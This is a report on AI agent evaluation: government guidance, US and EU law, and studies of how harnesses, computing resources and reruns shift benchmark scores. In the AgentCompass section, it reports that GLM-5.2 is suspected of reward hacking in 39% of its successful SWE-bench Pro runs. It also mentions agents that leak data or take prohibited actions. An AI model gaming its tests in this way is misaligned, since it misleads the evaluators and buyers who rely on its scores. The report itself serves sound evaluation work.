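Some evaluators look to governments and standards bodies to set a baseline, because no company can make its rivals accept one. By December 2026, several governments had published advice on testing AI, and the European Union and three US states had passed laws that place duties on the largest developers. The advice is voluntary and lets testers choose the harness and budget for an agent test. Much of the US advice is still in draft.

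### International guidance that leaves agents for later

The broadest agreement so far is the July 2026 *Best Practice* on automated evaluation from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. China is not a member. The advice is for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the model's developer.

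It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades each response, and assumes that the evaluator is using an existing benchmark. Most of it concerns capabilities. The Network leaves out tests of safeguards, conduct (which it calls "propensity evaluations") and agents. It says that many of its practices also suit agents, but that agents raise further questions about reliability, harness design and isolated environments. It refers readers with those questions to other documents, including a NIST draft and an example protocol from METR.

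The steps are still easy to apply to a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. The evaluator first states why the test is needed and defines precisely what it should measure. "Repairing faults in Python projects" would be a reasonable definition, but "programming ability" would be too broad because the benchmark covers only twelve projects in one language. The evaluator then surveys the available benchmarks, reads some of their tasks, and checks whether the answers have leaked into training data or the best models already score too high to tell apart. A careful evaluator following these steps in 2026 might well have chosen a different benchmark.

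The next step is to design the protocol, which the Network defines as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". Each evaluator is therefore supposed to write its own protocol. The Network gives advice on writing a good one but does not provide a common protocol for everybody to use.

The Network takes a middle position on whether setups should be shared or tailored. It says graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model in a comparison, but how far to standardize prompts and settings depends on the aim. This is close to OpenAI's view that the claim should determine the setup. But two evaluators could follow the advice exactly and still publish different scores for the same model if one used mini-SWE-agent and the other used Codex.

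The most specific advice concerns tuning. The Network recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate parts:

- An exploratory set of about two to five items, for trying things out by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

Following this guidance would stop a company from inflating its score by trying ten harnesses and publishing the best result, but it would also make the score less precise. If a quarter of SWE-bench Verified is left for the final test, the score is based on 125 tasks instead of 500. For a model that solves about 70% of tasks, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks grows from about 4 points to about 8. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and accepts a smaller tuning share for a large benchmark.

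The split can also make scores harder to compare. If a benchmark has no split, evaluators should make their own and document it. Two careful evaluators could then report results on different tasks, much as OpenAI and Epoch AI did when they excluded different parts of SWE-bench Verified. Benchmark authors could prevent this by publishing one split.

Once the code is ready, the Network recommends small pilot runs before the full test, several trials per item, and complete logs. It also recommends recording the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all the settings. As part of debugging, evaluators should read transcripts for misunderstandings and reward hacking, and compare early results with the developer's published scores. A large discrepancy may mean that the provider is serving a degraded version of the model.

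The glossary also describes preregistration as best practice. In preregistration, researchers agree on their experiments and a draft of the report before they start testing the model. The audit by Reuel and colleagues suggests that this is still extremely rare.

Disagreements at the Network's earlier meetings may explain why it began with a narrow subject. Members and companies met in San Diego in 2025, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed, including that evaluations should have clear objectives and be repeatable by others. Participants could not agree on how flexible report templates should be. They agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but the best way to do so was still unsettled.

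The Network met again in Seoul when it completed the July document. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to what agents can do, so guidance on agents was still only planned at that point.

### The Engineering Playbook

AISI has also published practical help of its own. Its Engineering Playbook, released on 18 June 2026, describes the equipment and working methods that a team needs around a runner such as Inspect. AISI divides these into five layers:

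- **Evaluate** covers the software for building and running repeatable tests, including tests of agents.
- **Isolate** covers safe places to run untrusted code, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- **Connect** manages calls to model providers, so that an organisation can audit them and control costs.
- **Run** gives researchers a machine, data and computing power.
- **Scale** covers supercomputers for hosting the largest open-weight models.

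A team can adopt one layer or copy the whole arrangement. AISI published its code where it could, because it found that every team attempting serious evaluations was building much of this from scratch. For instance, any team testing agents on cyberattacks needs an environment where the agents can run hostile code without reaching real computers, whatever benchmark it uses.

The Playbook has no legal force, so its influence will depend on how many teams choose to use it. AISI calls it a snapshot and "not a finished product". Inspect is a fairly encouraging precedent. Apollo Research tried it for three months, then retired its own framework and now builds all its new evaluations in Inspect. Common infrastructure reduces accidental differences between tests, such as missing logs or containers that fail under load, but evaluators still decide how many tokens an agent gets and which harness it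 runs in.

### American drafts and a small test platform

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and guidance for the United States. Its US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The centre's main document on testing is NIST AI 800-2, released as a draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary, voluntary guidance for people who evaluate language models and agents. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Unlike the Network's document, the draft includes agents, and the Network refers its readers to it.

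Under the draft, evaluators designing a protocol should balance comparability, similarity to real use, cost and getting good performance from the model. These aims often conflict. A researcher comparing two models may want the same 250-step limit for both, while a company choosing an agent for long projects may want a limit close to what it would allow in practice. The guidance helps evaluators notice these conflicts and explain their choices, but evaluators can resolve them in different ways.

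Comments on the draft of 800-2 closed on 31 March. The Network was still citing the initial draft in July, and the NIST centre's list of announcements does not include a final version. That list is weak evidence because it also omits the draft, but it is safest to treat 800-2 as unfinished.

A different part of NIST has started running tests itself. NIST (2026) introduced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in an overview dated 24 July 2026. Organisations supply a dataset and a task, and developers submit models. NIST then tests all the models on data the developers can't see, using the same metrics and scoring. Hiding the data prevents anyone from training a model on the answers, which is also why ARC Prize keeps most of its games private.

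Among the American efforts, AITE comes closest to an official common test, because NIST runs the comparison as well as advising on it. It launched with only three tests and results from one model. Participation is voluntary, and NIST plans to expand it in four phases, eventually aiming for hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains.

The public results will list the dataset, task, model, metric, score and uncertainty. That may be enough for tests in which a model labels images or answers questions. If AITE later adds agents, the results will also need to list the harness and budget to avoid the problem ARC Prize had before it labelled its two kinds of result.

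The centre's newest draft concerns uplift, which is how much an AI system improves what a person can do. An uplift study compares people who use the system with people who have only the usual resources, such as an internet search:

*U* = (success rate with the AI system) − (success rate without it)

NIST announced a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use an AI system. If 45% of people complete a laboratory planning task with the system and 30% complete it without, the uplift is 15 percentage points. An uplift study is closer to real use than a benchmark score because it includes the person. But the result still depends on the software through which people use the model, so evaluators need to describe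 that software.

### Standards for agents and standards for testing them

NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, though its aims are mostly outside agent evaluation. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, lists industry-led standards, support for open-source protocols and work on security risks. In slides from April, NIST (2026) described work on identifying agents and controlling what they may access, alongside research on measuring and evaluating them.

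Standards for identity and access can make agents safer to use without making their scores comparable. If every company adopted the same way for an agent to prove who authorised it to read a customer's files, testers could more easily check whether an agent exceeded its permissions. They would still have to agree on the tasks, the number of attempts and what counts as a failure.

The research on measurement is more directly relevant. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes work to show users the reasoning, tool calls and evidence behind an agent's decisions, so that software can check the output systematically. NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, a report on benchmark statistics which recommends that evaluators state the statistical model behind their analysis. This matters because a margin of error can refer to repeated runs of the same tasks or to a new set of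 similar tasks, and the second is usually larger.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that standardized evaluation was among the most repeated requests from organisations that responded to NIST's questions about agent security. The frameworks the respondents cited included ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. These are useful for managing risk, but they don't specify how to run or score an agent benchmark.

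A NIST contractor report lists testing methods and metrics among the areas where people have said standards are urgently needed. It offers a possible way to judge whether AI standards achieve their goals, such as promoting innovation, reducing harm and increasing public trust. It makes sense to check this before making a standard compulsory, because a method can be easy to audit and still measure the wrong thing.

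### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring a standard protocol. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act doesn't name any such protocol, so providers can't look up which harness or budget to use.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives more detail. As the Network notes, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to measure, not a flaw in the test. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test.

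These requirements concern the quality of an evaluation, and different methods can meet them. The requirements can also conflict. For example, ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness is closer to how people use OpenAI's models, but its Standard harness is easier to reproduce.

American state laws focus on disclosure and oversight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

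Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

Requirements to publish a framework, report incidents or hire an auditor do not specify the harness, budget or grader to use in an evaluation. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, but two companies could both pass after testing their agents in very different ways. Voluntary guidance may partly fill this gap. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, so a finished version of NIST AI 800-2 could become a reference point without being compulsory.

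### Comparisons, purchases and audits

AISI argues that agreement on standards between leading institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. An evaluator in Canada could then use a British result without first working out how the British team defined a successful run.

NIST expects sound evaluation practices to inform procurement decisions. According to NIST, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the US government, to support evaluation when agencies acquire AI through a platform called USAi. A purchasing department can require suppliers to follow an evaluation method without a law, and a supplier that wants the contract will probably comply. Government purchasing might therefore spread a common method faster than legislation.

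The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to the draft, points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, legal compliance and insurance, and asks NIST to address evaluation for certification. An insurer that bases its prices on an agent's failure rate needs to know whether another tester would have counted the same failures.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the most detailed case for stricter requirements. It draws on a study of 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. NIST's draft presents the number of attempts as a setting that trades cost against uncertainty, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic part of the protocol.

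A single run may not show how consistent an agent is. Suppose agent A always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 70% chance of solving any task on any attempt. Both average 70%. Over five attempts at each task, A solves 70% of the tasks on all five attempts, but B does so for only about 17% (0.7⁵). A company using A can learn which tasks to give to a person instead, but one using B can't tell in advance which attempts will fail.

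The Princeton researchers also recommend varying the wording of instructions, altering data formats and introducing faults such as tool timeouts. They found that agents often coped with real technical failures but could fail when someone rephrased a request. Across the models they studied, released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly.

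They compare this with aviation, where systems must meet reliability targets before entering service, and the targets are stricter where a failure would do more harm. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Princeton, in its filing on agent security, argued for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability in critical infrastructure.

Testing against such a target takes a lot of runs. If an agent fails with probability *f* on each independent run, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *f*, a tester who sees no failures needs:

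*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*) ≈ 3/*f*

Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Showing 99.999% takes about 300,000, which would cost roughly $550,000 at the average price per run in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard study. One pass through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified couldn't establish either figure, even with a perfect score. The runs must also resemble the agent's real work, and a few wrong answer keys in a benchmark would make the target impossible to meet. The aviation comparison therefore supports requiring better evidence for dangerous uses, but a certificate based on today's benchmarks would overstate how reliable an agent has been shown to be.

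### The risk of fixing a method too early

In August, NIST introduced another draft in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which argues that people use AI in too many ways for one approach to suit every organisation. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, and it applies to agents as well as simpler systems. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) presents it as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

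A hospital and a software company need different tests, because the hospital might care most about whether an agent recognises when to ask a doctor, while the company cares whether the agent's repairs work. But if each designs its own test, a developer can't use the results to show which of two models is better in general. NIST's framework is meant to help an organisation decide whether a system meets its needs, so it complements a common benchmark more than it competes with one.

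In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute accepts that more closely aligned evaluation practices would make results easier to compare. But it warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For example, if an official test always used the same public tasks and harness, developers could train their models to do well in exactly those conditions.

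Hidden tasks reduce this risk, and the Canadian institute proposes withholding part of each test set from public release, although it calls the right amount an open question. Some risk remains because a company can still train a model to work well in a known harness. A standards body could allow two or three harnesses, or change them from time to time, though each change would make old scores harder to compare with new ones.

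The institute also wants evaluators to publish as much as they safely can, but to share dangerous datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards only with trusted parties. A rule requiring everyone to publish every trajectory would conflict with this.

AI is also progressing fast enough to make some standards obsolete before they are widely used. The best official scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% in March 2026 to at least 70% in November, whichever harness ARC Prize used. A regulation that named this benchmark in spring as a measure of the best models would already need revision.

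This is a strong argument against writing particular benchmarks or token limits into law. It is much weaker against rules about keeping logs, repeating runs and testing on fresh tasks, which would have been as useful for the March models as for the November ones. Standards bodies could make those rules firm now and put benchmarks and token limits in a separate list that they update every few months.

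## How far scores move when only the harness changes

The disagreement over shared harnesses and tailored setups depends partly on how much the harness affects results. Changing the harness could alter models' scores, their ranking, or both. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the Harness Card, quote results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) in which the harness changed two models' scores but not their order. On a small selection of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

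Each model lost 34 points when the harness changed, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its 22-point lead. The two tests would lead to the same choice between the models, but they could lead to opposite conclusions about whether to trust either one with software repairs.

### Gaps in published scores

HAL's gaps are unusually large (nearly 48 points for o4-mini), possibly because the two harnesses have very different purposes. SWE-agent is built for editing code, whereas Kapoor and colleagues also used the general-purpose harness for airline customer service and reproducing research papers.

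Other gaps are smaller, but still larger than most differences between leading models. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that the harness alone could change GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports GPT-5 leaderboard entries ranging from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 49.6% in Codex. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale AI's setup and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points, while the six leading models in Scale AI's setup spanned 4.9 points.

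These figures show that scores move, but they probably exaggerate the typical effect because people tend to quote the largest gaps they find. Public leaderboard entries also come from different teams, which may have chosen different budgets or reasoning settings.

*AgentCompass* compared its own results with official scores from developers and benchmark leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official score on DeepSearchQA, a web-research benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 15 points above its official score on SWE-bench Pro. Where two official scores existed, the team used the closer one, which gives the smaller gap. The harness may not explain all of the gaps, because the team also chose the model that graded DeepSearchQA answers.

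### Three models in three harnesses

To measure the harness's effect directly, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses of their own. They drew 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, keeping roughly the original mix of difficulty, and ran every combination twice. They kept the tasks, containers, grader and limits (50 steps per task and 120 seconds per step) the same.

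The minimal harness adds every step to the conversation, shows the model raw error messages and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarises older steps, retrieves the relevant ones, offers fewer tools and retries after temporary failures. The full harness also checks the model's work at each step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier checkpoint.

The table shows average scores over the two runs, in per cent. Variances are in squared percentage points.

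| Harness | GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 | Variance across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 52.5 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 1.72 |
| Improved | 56.5 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 1.17 |
| Full | 65.5 | 63.5 | 60.5 | 4.22 |
| Variance across harnesses | 29.56 | 12.17 | 13.72 | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. GLM-5.1's three scores have a mean of 58.17 and lie 5.67 below, 1.67 below and 7.33 above it. The squares of these distances are 32.11, 2.78 and 53.78, so the variance is 29.56. In the improved harness, the three models' scores have a mean of 58 and squared distances of 2.25, 0.25 and 1, so the variance is 1.17.

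Averaging the last row and the last column gives:

Harness variance = (29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3 = 18.48

Model variance = (1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3 = 2.37

The ratio is 18.48 / 2.37 ≈ 7.8. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their claim that, on long tasks and among comparable leading models, the harness often affects the score more than the model does.

Both averages include an interaction, which is the extent to which some models benefit more than others from a particular harness. The total variance of the nine scores can be split into three parts:

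19.04 = 16.67 (harness) + 0.56 (model) + 1.81 (interaction)

The harness part is the variance of the three harnesses' average scores, 53.2, 58.0 and 63.2. The model part is small because the three models' averages are all between 57.2 and 59.0. About three-quarters of the 2.37 is therefore interaction between model and harness, so even the modest differences between models depended mostly on the harness.

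The trajectories suggest why the scores rose. In the minimal harness, models often found a plausible repair but ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and test commands that hadn't tested anything, so the model could correct them.

### How far the 7.8 can be trusted

The ratio of harness variance to model variance depends heavily on which models are compared. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that scored within 0.8 points of one another on a public coding leaderboard, because their claim concerns comparable models. This kept the model variance small. If GPT-5.4 had scored ten points lower in every harness, the harness variance would still be 18.48, but the model variance would rise to 18.67 and the ratio would fall to about 1.

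The minimal harness also inflates the ratio. Without it, the harness variance falls to 9.02, the model variance rises to 2.69, and the ratio drops to about 3.3. The team designed this harness as a bare baseline, but it seems weaker than a simple harness needs to be. Mini-SWE-agent, which is also simple, reached 65% on the full benchmark with older models. That is about as high as any score in the table, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and limits differ.

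The order of the models is more vulnerable to chance. Comparing each pair of the three models across each pair of the three harnesses gives nine comparisons, and the order reversed in six of them. Three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a percentage point, which is one extra success in 200 runs.

Six is also the most reversals this design can produce. Two models can finish in only two orders, so any pair must finish in the same order under at least two of the three harnesses. That leaves at most two reversals for each of the three pairs. If the order of the models were random in each harness, all six reversals would appear 47% of the time. The reversals are therefore consistent with the three models being equally good and their order varying by chance.

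Chance variation in scores is hard to estimate from two runs. The paired runs never differed by more than one point, which suggests very little variation. But if these agents varied as much as the ones Bjarnason and colleagues tested, two runs on 100 tasks would typically differ by about 2 to 5 points. Newer models may be more consistent, but nine pairs this close are still surprising.

At the noise levels Bjarnason and colleagues found, chance alone would produce a model variance of roughly 0.9 to 6 squared points in this experiment. The observed model variance of 2.37 falls well within that range, but the harness variance of 18.48 is far above it. The experiment is good evidence that these harnesses changed the scores, but weak evidence that they changed which model is best. A larger study could estimate the noise separately. *MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out to do this for medical tasks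 by treating repeated runs as a fourth source of variation.

### A rerun that moved as much as a change of harness

The same difficulty affects a smaller test on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent talks to a simulated user and updates a database. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four harnesses that come with the benchmark. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once, at temperature zero. The table shows the share of tasks each combination solved.

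| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by 0.267 across harnesses, or four tasks out of 15. When the team repeated one combination unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with tool-calling, the score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now succeeded. With a single run per combination, a two-task difference between harnesses could easily be luck. The team found no statistically significant difference between the best and worst harness for any of the three models.

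The most convincing pattern is that all three models did worst in the react harness. The changes in model ranking are less concerning than the team suggests, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was first or tied for first in every harness. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o changed places, and they were never more than one task apart.

### Seven harnesses and ten models

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison that tested ten models in seven existing harnesses on 274 general office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a repository. Each task has several separately graded parts, so an agent can earn partial credit. An agent that leaks sensitive data or takes a prohibited action gets zero for the whole task. Each combination ran once.

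| Model | Lowest average score | Highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5 (Nanobot) | 73.1 (OpenClaw) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.2 (Nanobot) | 69.6 (Goose) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.5 (Nanobot) | 69.5 (Claude Code) |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.8 (Nanobot) | 70.3 (OpenCode) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.8 (Codex) | 69.9 (Goose) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.3 (OpenClaw) | 69.5 (Codex) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.9 (Nanobot) | 68.3 (Codex) |
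| Kimi K3 | 60.0 (Claude Code) | 69.5 (OpenCode) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.2 (Nanobot) | 59.6 (Hermes) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 25.9 (Goose) | 65.1 (OpenCode) |

For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness were 5 to 9.5 points apart. Qwen3.8-27B was the exception, with a gap of 39 points. In Goose, it often tried to open files with a "read" tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models used the command line instead, but Qwen often failed to recover. A tester who had run Qwen only in Goose would have badly underestimated it.

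No harness was best for every model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was the top model in six of the seven. In the seventh, Nanobot, it finished 0.7 points behind GLM-5.3-Flash. Most of the other models had averages too close together to rank firmly from the table.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a harness for each model improves scores. They picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks, then compared these choices with a single shared harness on other tasks. On this benchmark, tailoring the harness changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction, but it raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

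Stronger models' scores varied less between harnesses. The correlation between a model's average score and its sensitivity to the harness was −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen. Part of this correlation comes from the calculation itself, because a model that fails badly in one harness gets both a lower average and a larger spread. Other studies don't show a consistent trend. In the three-by-three experiment, GLM-5.1 had the highest score and also gained the most from a better harness. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of fully completed tasks varied by 9 points in Harness-Bench, so evaluators can't assume that the harness won't affect better models.

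### Why the studies give such different ratios

The same variance formula applies to the scores in Harness-Bench and AgentCompass. For Harness-Bench, the table below includes only the eight models that the team accessed through commercial services, which excludes Gemma and Qwen. *AgentCompass* ran seven models on SWE-bench Pro in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, with three runs of each combination.

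| Study | Models | Harnesses | Harness variance | Model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 | 3 | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Harness-Bench | 8 | 7 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| AgentCompass, SWE-bench Pro | 7 | 2 | 6.9 | 171 | 0.04 |

The AgentCompass models' scores in mini-SWE-agent ranged from 39% to 79%. With models this far apart, the variance between models was about 25 times the variance between harnesses. The top model, GLM-5.2, may have gained some of its lead through reward hacking, which the team suspected in 39% of its successful runs in mini-SWE-agent. Without GLM-5.2, the ratio is still more than 13 to 1.

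Whether the model or the harness affects scores more depends on which models and harnesses are compared, so no single ratio can settle the question. The harness has the larger effect when closely matched models run in very different harnesses, while the model has the larger effect when strong and weak models run in two good harnesses. According to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), another analysis, ALE-Claw, also found a wider spread across models than across harnesses.

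### Can one number describe a harness?

If a harness helped every model equally, testers could correct for it and compare scores from different harnesses. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, tried something similar with public results from four coding benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method for estimating the ability of exam candidates and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, the probability that an agent solves a task is:

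*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* + *k* − *d*))

Here *m* is the model's ability, *k* is the harness's contribution and *d* is the task's difficulty. Two models in the same harness share the same *k*, so the one with the higher *m* is always more likely to succeed. Because the formula has no interaction between model and harness, changing the harness can't change the order of the models except by luck.

The team hid all the results for some pairings of model and harness, then used an additive formula to predict them from the model's results elsewhere and the harness's results with other models. On SWE-bench Verified, the formula ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93.0% of the time, compared with 94.9% when it was fitted with the hidden results included and 85.2% when it used only task difficulty. The results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 were similar, so the additive formula works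 well on both benchmarks.

It is less informative about models of similar ability. The models in the data range from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a formula can easily separate those two while missing small interactions among the top models. The team also couldn't reliably estimate the effects of many harnesses, because 46 of the 72 appeared only once.

Even in this formula, changing the harness can matter as much as switching between top models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated ability is 0.22 higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's, and Terminus-2's contribution is 0.22 higher than Claude Code's. Either difference would raise the chance of solving a task from 50% to about 55%. If one company reported GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus-2 and another reported Gemini 3.1 Pro in Claude Code, the formula would predict the same score for both.

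Zhang and colleagues cite this study in support of their claim, but its estimates don't fit that claim very well. Model abilities span a wider range (about −5.0 to 3.7) than harness contributions (about −3.0 to 1.5). Because the claim is limited to comparable models, however, these ranges don't refute it.

Ge and colleagues warn that their formula may stop working as companies train models for specialised harnesses. In a possible example from Harness-Bench, Kimi K3 averaged 66.0 across the seven harnesses, and Claude Code's average was 0.9 points above that of the average harness. Adding these figures predicts about 67 for the pair, but the actual score was 60.0. *SciWorkBench* (2026) found the same kind of mismatch on scientific tasks, where switching from Codex to Claude Code helped some of its four models and hurt others. The Center for AI Safety's results in Terminus-2, where Claude Opus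 4.6 overtook GPT-5.4, may be another example.

### Which leads survive

The results in *AgentCompass* allow a rough test of how large one model's lead over another must be to hold when the harness changes. The paper tested seven models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands on both SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. Seven models make 21 pairs on each benchmark, 42 in total. The table groups the pairs by the size of the lead in mini-SWE-agent and shows how many reversed in OpenHands.

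| Lead in mini-SWE-agent | Pairs | Reversed in OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 19 | 5 |
| 10 points or more | 23 | 2 |

Both large reversals involve DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek led by 28 points in mini-SWE-agent (72% vs. 44%) but trailed by about one point in OpenHands (62% vs. 63%). No lead of more than four points in OpenHands reversed in mini-SWE-agent. A large lead can thus be misleading when one of the models performs poorly in the harness, as Qwen did in Goose. Testers can often detect this by reading a few trajectories or trying a second harness.

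Changing the harness usually doesn't change the ranking of models that differ greatly in strength or are generations apart. On SWE-bench Pro, the top four models ranked in the same order in both harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, newer models from Anthropic and Google generally scored higher than older or smaller ones, whatever harness each entry used.

A gap of two or three points between current top models is weak evidence that one is better until someone has reproduced it in another harness, with enough runs to rule out chance. If the two scores come from different harnesses, even a gap of 10 or 15 points may be due to the harness alone.

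Absolute scores carry over least well from one harness to another. In HAL's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at least half of these coding tasks in SWE-agent but fewer than half in the general-purpose harness, so a buyer who required at least half would have accepted or rejected it depending on the harness. The buyer needs a test in the harness they plan to use.

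## What still differs when everyone uses the same harness

Two testers who run the same model in the same version of mini-SWE-agent on the same benchmark can still get different scores. The differences can come from the computers that run the tasks, the service that supplies the model, faults in the tasks, answers the agent can access, and luck. These usually change a score by a few points, but some have changed it by 10 to 20, as much as switching harnesses often does.

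### Memory limits and killed containers

Anthropic noticed that computing resources affect scores when its Terminal-Bench 2.0 results didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its computer cluster. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* explains that the discrepancy came from how the cluster enforced each task's memory and processor settings.

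Container software has two such settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the computer reserves for a container, and the limit is the point at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster set both to the amount each task specified, so if a task specified 4 GB of memory, a momentary spike to 4.1 GB could end a run that was about to succeed. The official leaderboard used a service that tolerates short spikes.

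Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources (1×) to no limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1× to 2.1% at 3× and 0.5% with no limit, and the score rose by 6 points in total.

The score didn't rise in proportion to the fall in errors. When the limit was raised from 1× to 3×, errors fell by 3.7 points, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. From 3× to no limit, errors fell by only 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4 points.

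The later gain came from agents that used the extra resources to solve tasks in new ways. In the bn-fit-modify task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. Tight limits therefore favor agents that use few resources, because heavier methods need a looser limit to succeed.

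The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 tasks ten times each, and raising the memory to five times the baseline increased the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed resource allocation and a separate limit, then checking that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the specified resources met this test. Anthropic also advises readers to doubt leads of under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

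The experiment is good evidence that resources change scores, but weaker evidence that they change rankings. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, though its size varied, and Anthropic didn't rigorously test other companies' models. If every model gained 6 points from unlimited memory, their order would stay the same. The bn-fit-modify example suggests that the gains would be unequal, but Anthropic doesn't report by how much.

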